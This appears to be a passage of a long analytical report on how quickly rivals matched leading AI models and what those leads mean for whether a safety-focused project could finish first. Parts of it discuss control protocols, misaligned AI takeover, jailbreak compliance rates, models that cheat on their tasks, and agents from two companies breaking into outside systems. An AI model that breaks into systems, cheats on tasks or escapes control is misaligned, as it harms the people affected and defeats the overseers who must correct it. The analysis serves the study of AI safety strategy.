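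The Chinese government was no more receptive, describing the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". The state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global AI governance. Amodei had asked for export controls and cooperation in the same essay, so China had reason to doubt that the slowdown would apply equally to both sides.

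## Why some leads shrank faster than others

The table shows the months from each model's public release, or from the restricted launch for Claude Mythos Preview, until a rival matched it. The scores come from Epoch's general index, except in the last row, which covers only hacking.

| Leading model | Released | Months until the nearest US rival matched it | Months until a Chinese or open-weight model matched it |
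|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 11.5 (Anthropic) | 14 to 16 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 2 to 3 (Anthropic, then Google) | 5 to 7 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 3 (xAI) | 8 to 12 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.4 (Google) | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | under 1 (OpenAI) | 6 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), hacking | April 2026 | under 1 (OpenAI, for the first published result) | more than 6 |

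The eight-month figure for Gemini 3 Pro is measured up to Kimi K3, whose score on the index is an unofficial estimate. The table leaves out the training pauses of 2026 because nobody can show that they let a rival match a particular model sooner.

In every row, an American company caught up before any Chinese or open-weight developer did. Since GPT-4, no model has stayed ahead of its American rivals for more than three and a half months. Chinese and open-weight developers have taken between five and twelve months to catch up, with no clear trend.

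Rivals caught up with o1 faster than with GPT-4 partly because the two advances were of different kinds. To match GPT-4, a rival needed the processors, data and experience for a similarly large pre-training run. With o1, OpenAI added a new training stage to a base model, and its rivals already had base models. DeepSeek's two main reasoning runs took less than twelve days, so most of its delay came from working out the method.

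### Ideas that followers could copy

A follower knows that a method works, which the leader had to find out. A leading company spreads its researchers and processors over many ideas, most of which fail, while a follower can concentrate on the one that succeeded. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one man had done it. Its examples are OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information about it.

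Published methods save more time, but they help leaders too. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave every developer a tested method for training a reasoning model, including companies with far more computing power than DeepSeek. Epoch notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature and can copy a smaller rival's improvements, especially if the rival publishes its models.

Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, while others have moved in the opposite direction. According to Epoch, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch suspects that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves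 therefore probably help a leader's American rivals more than its Chinese ones. That would fit the table, but nobody has measured the effect.

Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model, perhaps for three months, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If copying had given them everything they needed, they could have skipped most of those experiments.

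### Why catching up costs less than leading

Developers keep finding ways to train models to a given level of ability with less compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could control AI, published an unusually high estimate of this trend. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level had been falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

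Scher combined Epoch's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 20 points.
2. List the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed.
3. Plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope shows how quickly the compute requirement fell.
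4. Repeat this at intervals of five points and combine the slopes.

GPT-4 was the first model in the data to reach 20 points, and the compute needed for that score then fell 8.6-fold a year until July 2025. The median across all score levels is a 16-fold fall a year, which means the requirement halves about every three months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of 57-fold, rounded to 60, which implies a halving every two months.

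The higher figure depends heavily on one level. At 45 points, the compute requirement seems to have fallen almost 30,000-fold a year, partly because the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and Scher acknowledges that nobody improved the algorithms that much in a week. Without the 45-point level, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median hardly changes. As a check, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the data, which gave 44-fold and 16-fold.

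Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind criticised the estimate in the comments. He first argued that those two models drove the result, but withdrew the point after seeing Scher's checks. He still thought the method exaggerated the trend, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and more test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also need less training partly because they use more compute when they answer. But Scher's and Shah's figures were not far apart. Scher's overall judgment is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold in one case over the following year.

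Other estimates are lower. The best-known one, for pre-training from 2012 to 2023, is threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists it with two newer estimates of sixfold and tenfold, and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Epoch distrusts all such figures, since companies rarely disclose their training compute and each trend is fitted to only a few models. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the compute, and extrapolating from those two models would imply a 244-million-fold saving in a year.

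These rates can give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Suppose that the leader trained a model with k times the compute its follower can afford, and that the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of c each year. If the follower's budget stays the same, it can afford a model at that level after

t = 12 × log k / log c months.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Follower has a third of the leader's compute | Follower has a tenth |
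|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

With Epoch's best guess, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind. Chinese developers have usually been closer than that, perhaps because their training budgets were more than a tenth of the leader's or were growing. The formula also assumes that the leader trained its model as efficiently as anyone could at the time. A company in a hurry may train less efficiently, which lets a follower match it sooner. Epoch guesses that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1, yet R1's May 2025 update came within half a point of o1 after five months. Epoch calls its o1 figure speculative, so this comparison doesn't settle which rate is right.

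These estimates also overstate how much of the saving came from better algorithms. Epoch thinks much of it came from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Such an estimate normally counts only the compute the follower used, so some of the follower's apparent efficiency comes from compute used by the company that trained the stronger model. Scher deliberately includes models trained on such text, because a follower can use them. His figure therefore already includes the gains from distillation, and they shouldn't be added to it.

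### Distillation through a paid interface

A company that sells access to a model has to show customers its answers, and a customer can train another model on them. A developer doing this prepares a large set of questions, often with a model's help, and sends them to the stronger model through the paid interface. It then discards the bad replies and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The weaker model learns how the stronger one works through a problem, without most of the trial and error the stronger one needed. A developer can also pay the stronger model's provider to have that model grade its own model's answers.

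Distillation takes little data compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to pre-train models. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $100,000. Epoch also writes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, an amount that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

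The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs show how much ability this can transfer. DeepSeek built them on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
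| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled model with 14 billion parameters kept most of R1's ability in mathematics, but the smallest one lost almost two thirds of it. All the distilled models scored lower than R1, so distillation can bring a follower close to a leader but not past it. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many kinds of task. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, which is probably not enough to cover a tenfold compute gap.

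US agencies made their most detailed accusations on 8 September 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns", according to an NSA notice. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

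Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek used American models to help train V3 and R1, particularly in reasoning, writing and agent tasks. The agencies also said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the customer's country, and spread their requests over many premium accounts to avoid usage limits. Anthropic said the same month that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns.

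China rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and said that China's progress came from its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, but it also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The state-owned newspaper complained that the advisory contained no evidence.

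The companies have said less. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. In September it declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show how much of the catch-up came from distillation. The number of tokens a company took is a poor guide to how much its model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and no developer has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. The benefit also varies by subject. In Epoch's comparison of the distilled Qwen models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH, an easier mathematics test. The Institute for Progress's calculation that distillation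 closes about half of the gap is therefore one of several possible estimates.

CISA's acting director warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap". In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that the copies lacked the full abilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both could be right if distillation narrows the lead but cannot eliminate it.

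### Computing power

Computing power probably does the most to preserve a lead. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The comparison leaves out richer Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so it overstates the gap between the largest American and Chinese developers.

A company with more compute can train larger models, serve more customers and, above all, run more experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI companies buy. Some inventions also help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Epoch's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports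 a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A company with little compute may therefore struggle to discover the next major method, even if it can copy the method later.

Epoch weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much. It thinks the American lead is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. The lead could widen even if the compute gap doesn't change, because companies with more compute can run more AI systems to speed up their own research.

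### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits these controls with helping to create a U.S. lead of about seven months. He argues in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that closing the loopholes would extend that lead to years. DeepSeek admitted that it did not have enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, which supports his claim that China is short of them. But American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, the controls did not stop it from building the model. His estimate of a lead of years assumes that the government can close nearly every loophole at once.

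Renting chips abroad was the largest legal loophole. Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from importing the chips but let them rent the same ones overseas, mainly in South-East Asia. Overseas rental supplies an estimated 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could supply 32% by 2027, according to figures in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). The limit is higher than the 512 processors DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning runs, but probably far too low to train a model as large as K3 in a useful time. Nvidia has also told partners in South-East Asia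 that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

The first reported effects are delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. These forecasts are anonymous, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the worst of them depend on a complete cut-off. Moonshot is already looking for more capacity in Europe.

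For China as a whole, the loss might be modest. Losing 23% of its compute would be equivalent to losing one to three months of efficiency gains, if efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year. Companies that rent most of their chips would lose much more. If Moonshot released a flagship once a year instead of every six months, the average age of its best model would rise from three months to six, so its average lag would grow by three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before.

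Chinese chips cannot yet replace Nvidia's one for one. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips, if it can manufacture enough.

### Hidden reasoning and defences against copying

Companies can also make their models harder to copy by hiding the full text of the models' reasoning, as OpenAI has since o1. This text is especially valuable to a follower because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Without it, a follower can still train on the answers and summaries, but it has to work out many of the intermediate steps itself.

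Providers can also look for customers who behave like data collectors. The US advisory lists warning signs such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits. It suggests that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning they show, or quietly send suspicious customers to a weaker model. The strongest of these measures carry a commercial risk, because a provider that mistakes an honest customer for a data collector would be secretly selling it worse answers.

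The stronger defences against distillation seem to be having some effect. According to one of Reuters' sources, they were part of the reason Z.ai had not finished GLM-5.5, and they have also slowed Moonshot. But the new chip rule came only weeks after the companies strengthened these defences, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### What a safe project could control

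A safe project could control what it publishes and who can use its models. It could keep its algorithms private, as Yudkowsky recommended in 2017, and hide its models' reasoning. But secrecy about methods seems to delay rivals for only a limited time once a product is on sale. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4 or o1, yet rivals caught up with o1 within months.

Keeping the model itself private would protect a lead better. Without access, competitors cannot distil the model or easily judge what it can do. But the company would then earn nothing from its best model, and it needs that money to buy the processors that preserve its lead. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was a compromise, but it could not hold back OpenAI, which already had the staff, the processors and probably a similar model in training.

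Secrecy can also conflict with safety work. Outside evaluators need to see a model's reasoning and the company's methods to check them, and each additional person with access could leak something. Publishing alignment research may help other developers make their systems safer. A safe project could publish that research and withhold its work on capabilities, but the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and much more useful to customers.

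The project would have only partial control over its staff. It could pay them well and divide the work so that few people know everything, but it couldn't make someone who leaves forget what they have learned. It could slow the general fall in training costs only slightly, by not publishing its own improvements, because universities and rival companies also contribute to that fall.

Export controls and the enforcement of rules against distillation depend on governments. A safe project could lobby for them, but the next administration could relax them or trade them away in negotiations with China. They also don't protect an American project against other American companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI can buy Nvidia's chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and train models at a similar scale. A company can refuse to serve domestic competitors, and Scher mentions reports that Anthropic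 once cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But domestic competitors hardly need another company's outputs to catch up, and they have usually been the first to do so.

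## What the gaps imply for the claim

MIRI's argument that a safe project would lose the race rests on three premises.

1. A safe project needs more time than a corner-cutting project with the same ideas and computing power.
2. At least one rival that is willing to cut corners is behind the safe project by less than that extra time.
3. Nobody stops that rival or slows it down.

If all three hold, the corner-cutting project finishes first and builds an unaligned AGI. The measured gaps between models are evidence only of how far behind the rivals are. We can't infer from them whether governments would step in, or how long alignment takes, since nobody has aligned an AGI yet. Someone who accepts every measured lag can still expect the safe project to win if they think alignment adds two weeks, or to lose even with a lead as long as GPT-4's if they think it adds twenty years.

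### The lead that the formula requires

Suppose that the corner-cutting path takes T months and the safe project starts L months ahead. The rival then finishes in month L + T. The safe project finishes in month T + M, where M is the required margin, the smaller of T/2 and 24 months in Yudkowsky's formula. The safe project is first if T + M is less than L + T. T appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

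L > min(T/2, 24).

For any lead of up to 24 months, the safe project wins only if T is less than twice the lead.

| Lead | Example from the record | Safe project wins if T is under |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro over OpenAI | 6 weeks |
| 4 months | Average lead over open-weight models in early 2026 | 8 months |
| 8 months | GPT-5 over Chinese developers | 16 months |
| 14 months | GPT-4 over Chinese developers | 28 months |
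| More than 24 months | None since ChatGPT | Any length |

Whether the claim holds therefore depends on T, and published views of T differ widely. In *AI 2040*, a policy scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act. That was at least 42 months away at publication, so the formula would require a lead of at least 21 months, which no developer has had since ChatGPT.

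T is shorter if it is measured from when AI systems can do AI research themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.), a proposal from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, says that such systems might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2040*, wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If T is one year, the required lead is six months, which is roughly the lead American companies as a group have over Chinese ones.

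These figures cover only the race to finish, not the pivotal act that has to follow. If that act takes three months, an eight-month lead is enough only when T is under 10 months, rather than under 16.

### Which rival counts

A safe project needs a long enough lead over the nearest rival that would cut corners, even if more careful rivals are closer behind. An American safe project would have a lead of a few weeks, or at best about three months, if another American company cut corners, and six to eight months if none did. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

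Real companies fall somewhere between the two extremes in Yudkowsky's comparison. If the reckless path takes time T, the safe project's safety work adds a fraction s to it, and its rival's adds a smaller fraction r, then the safe project needs a lead of more than (s − r) × T. With s at 50% and T at 12 months, it needs six months against a rival that does no safety work, but only 2.4 months if r is 30%. Several American models have had a lead of that size. Even so, a rival that does three fifths of the necessary safety work may still build an unaligned system after losing the race.

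The evidence about who cuts corners is thin. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. These results show weaker protection against misuse, but not how much time a company would spend on aligning an AGI. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. The American companies' record is mixed, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026.

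Anthropic also argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate. If so, as the safe project's lead shrank, the rivals behind it would also become less careful.

### Limits of the comparison

Benchmark scores measure what released models can do, while Yudkowsky's T is the time to a system that does not exist. A follower that matches the leader's score eight months later might take much more or much less than eight months to follow it to AGI, because the remaining progress could depend on an idea that no current model uses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A follower that found an idea of that size first could erase any lead in the table. If a leader found it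 and kept it secret, the public indexes would understate its lead.

For the same reason, today's lead is only a guess at the lead when the last stretch begins.

The Arbital proposition also gives both projects the same ideas and computing power, which few real followers have. Suppose that the rival needs c × T months where an equally equipped project would need T. The safe project then wins if

L > T/2 − (c − 1) × T,

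as long as T is under 48 months. If a shortage of chips makes the rival 25% slower, c is 1.25 and the required lead falls to T/4, so an eight-month lead is enough for any T under 32 months. If the rival is 10% faster because it copies the leader's methods and avoids its mistakes, c is 0.9 and the required lead rises to 0.6 × T. Eight months is then enough only for T under about 13.

Chinese developers probably have c above 1, because they have far less computing power and copying has not closed the gap. American rivals have c close to 1. The proposition's assumption of equal resources is therefore roughly right for the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where leads are shortest, but too pessimistic for the race with China.

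### If alignment takes little extra time

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, disputes the premise that a safe project needs a large lead. He has worked on what he calls prosaic alignment, which means aligning an AGI built with methods much like today's, without a new theory of intelligence. Developers would train the system they were going to build anyway and add techniques that make it do what people intend.

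Researchers call the extra time and resources needed to make an AI system safe the alignment tax. At 0%, a safe system takes no more to build than an unsafe one, and at 100%, nobody knows how to build a safe one. Christiano expects competition to be close, so he looks for methods with a tax low enough for companies to accept in the middle of a race. If alignment added 10% to development time instead of 50%, a three-month lead would be enough for any development time T under 30 months.

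Cheap methods can also spread. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might adopt and by trying out policies that regulators could later require (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, July 2025 interview). Each measure that a rival adopts raises r in the formula above, so the safe project needs a shorter lead.

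Events in 2026 somewhat support this view, since GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and OpenAI achieved that without a long halt.

But a warning in Soares' *Brainstorm* (2017) applies here. Removing a fault's symptoms is usually much easier than removing its cause, and a team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually silence its own alarms without making the system safe. Astra did well on tasks drawn from an incident OpenAI already understood, but within weeks OpenAI had to pause again and shelve Astra's first successor. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier problems, such as jailbreaks and models that cheat on their tasks. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could correct a mistake.

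Christiano himself expects some tax, and has predicted that developers will put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looks. If the risks look significant but subtle, he expects concern about them to delay development by three to six months. In the typical scenario where things go badly, he expects a delay of one to two years. He is predicting how long people will be willing to wait, and alignment could need more or less time. But a delay of one to two years is longer than any lead measured in 2026, so it could happen only if rivals slowed down too.

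### Spending a few months well

Others accept that a safe project will have only months and ask how it should use them. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, imagined the key events happening soon in a world much like today's, an approach he calls nearcasting. His example is Magma, a fictional AI company invented by Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon*, another group's study of the scenario, describes Magma as having between six months and two years to take special safety measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

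Magma's lead of more than six months is just long enough for Yudkowsky's formula, which requires a lead of at most six months if T is at most 12 months. But no American company has been six months ahead of its nearest American rival since GPT-4. Magma could have its lead in 2026 only if the other American companies progressed more slowly than they have so far, or agreed to wait.

Karnofsky also wants careful companies at the frontier. His *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of intervention, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. He acknowledges that the idea is highly controversial and that many of his readers assume such projects do more harm than good. A careful company that reaches the frontier also becomes another competitor for the other developers to race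 against.

Ryan Greenblatt, who put Kimi K3's pre-training eight months behind, sorts the possible responses into Plans A to D by how much time the people in charge are willing to secure. The AI Futures Project uses the same letters, and Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises the project's versions.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | About ten years, from 2030 to 2040 |
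| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI development | Whatever the sabotage adds to the American lead |
| C | A responsible leading company spends much of its lead on safety | A lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | The leading company races at full speed | None beyond what its safety staff can do during the race |

Plan C is closest to the present situation. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote a detailed roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. It has four phases:

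1. The company prepares until its AI systems make AI research labour about three times as productive.
2. It keeps building stronger models, tries to control them, and puts them to work on safety.
3. It pauses once its models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, if they could be trusted to. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. It hands that work over to the models and leaves them the rest of the lead, so that they can also proceed carefully.

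Greenblatt and Larsen would pause late because a stronger model can do more safety work in a month, and because researchers can then study systems close to the ones they will have to trust. They accept some risk of losing control before the pause so that they have more time during it. They would pause sooner if the lead were unusually large.

They also describe a case in which slowing down has almost no downside. If Chinese developers progress mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown slows them too. American companies could then match the pace China would reach on its own, which would give them the longest possible time to prepare. By Yudkowsky's formula, the lower end of Plan C's range, one month, is enough only if T is under two months, and the upper end is enough if T is under two years.

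Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because the company has too little time and has to go ahead even when the risk is substantial. They expect real companies to do worse, because companies will tend to build ever more capable models without stopping and to keep people formally in charge after the work has become too fast for them to follow.

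Soares' list suggests why a lead of a few months might be too short. Making an opaque system transparent throughout would take his imaginary team a number of months, and hardening it against people who try to trick it would take many months more. Repairs may also not last, because parts of a system that balance each other at one level of ability can fall out of balance at the next. Plan C's answer is that AI systems would do much of this work, faster than people could.

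In the roadmap's more drastic option, a responsible leader would stop increasing its models' capabilities, let rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety work that it then gives to whoever is ahead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* also lists being willingly overtaken as one way a leading company's plan might end, along with a coordinated pause of more than four months. Greenblatt and Larsen think company bosses would almost certainly refuse to give up the lead, and they doubt that competitors would use the safety methods properly. A company that let itself be overtaken would no longer need a lead, but the outcome would depend on how careful its rivals were.

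### When AI speeds up the research

A lead of a given length produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. With an eight-month lead, the leader's models can handle tasks four times as long as the follower's if task length doubles every four months, and about 2.2 times as long if it doubles every seven.

Mowshowitz made a similar point about Kimi K3. He said the Chinese lag was the shortest he had seen, but "the months are denser now", and he was not sure that it covered fewer generations of models than before. AISI's estimate of the open-weight cyber lag had recently fallen, but he thought the followers were still about as far behind in progress.

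The 2026 evidence of acceleration is mixed. AISI's hacking tests and Amodei's account of AI systems helping to build their successors both point to faster progress, though Amodei also wants to persuade governments to act. But on Epoch's general index, the frontier rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, barely faster than the earlier 14. Hacking ability and Anthropic's own work could be accelerating without a visible effect yet on an index that averages many subjects.

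Faster research would help the safe project only if safety work sped up as well. Suppose a project that cuts corners needs 24 months of research at human speed, and the safe project needs 12 months of extra work. If AI makes capability research three times as fast, the project that cuts corners needs only 8 months. How much the safe project's extra 12 months shrink depends on how much AI speeds up safety work.

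| Speed-up of safety work | Extra time the safe project needs |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 8 months |
| None | 12 months |

An eight-month lead is more than enough in the first case, slightly too short in the second and far too short in the third. The formula alone would give four months for an eight-month path, so it does not show the problem if safety work is harder to automate. Greenblatt and Larsen suspect that it is. They expect human understanding to become the bottleneck, because a company that cannot yet trust its models has to hold them back until its staff can check the models' work.

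The follower's speed matters too. A rival behind by eight months of ordinary progress could close that distance in under three months if it had the same AI help, which it might get by renting the leader's models or downloading open ones. The safe project would gain most by using its best models only for its own research, so that they didn't speed up rivals' work. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before such internal use would give up part of that advantage, unless every rival had to wait too.

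### A government project

The premise that rivals are close behind might no longer hold if a government combined the leading American companies into one project. That would end the race among them and leave China's best developer as the nearest rival. *AI 2040*'s Plan B also aims to widen the lead over China, but through sabotage.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. It could also protect the models better than companies can. The research organisation RAND found that companies may need government help to stop determined states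 from stealing a model's parameters.

Centralization alone would give the project only the lead that the United States already has, six to eight months, which is enough for T under 12 to 16 months. A longer lead would have to come from slowing China or speeding up American work. Anthropic, which does not propose a single project, wrote in May that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It cites an estimate that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The earlier formula for a follower with less computing power gives a similar range. An 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 12 months if the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, and about 26 months if it falls threefold.

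A lead of 12 months would be enough if T were under two years, and a lead of more than 24 months would satisfy the formula for any T. But these leads are a forecast of what several policies might achieve together, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if those policies passed. In the same paper, the company put the current American lead at several months or more.

A larger lead also helps only if the project uses it for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, warns that a project without enough caution and security could do more damage to national security than the present situation. Her proposed safeguards are meant to let the project stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger a pause, and a board with legal authority would have to approve each new stage of training after seeing a case that it was safe. The project would also keep the option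 of giving up the race if it found that it could not build AGI safely.

However, the government would be creating the project to beat China, so its leaders would have strong reasons never to use that option. China might respond with sabotage, theft or military threats, or by spending more on its own programme. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a division within the project to plan for such responses, and a team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement in case racing turns out to be the wrong strategy.

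### MIRI's case for a halt by agreement

Since 2017, MIRI has stopped looking for a safe project with a large enough lead. At a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher and colleagues presented an international agreement they had drafted. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do it safely, potentially for decades. If the agreement took effect, the premise that nobody stops the reckless rival would be false.

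It has four main parts:

- The coalition bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Governments find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Members ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.
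- Members stop violators by diplomacy and sanctions first, and by stronger means if those fail.

People could keep using today's models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The research ban is the most unusual part, and MIRI argues that limits on computing power would fail without it. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. The limits would have to tighten constantly, until inspectors were monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to prevent this.

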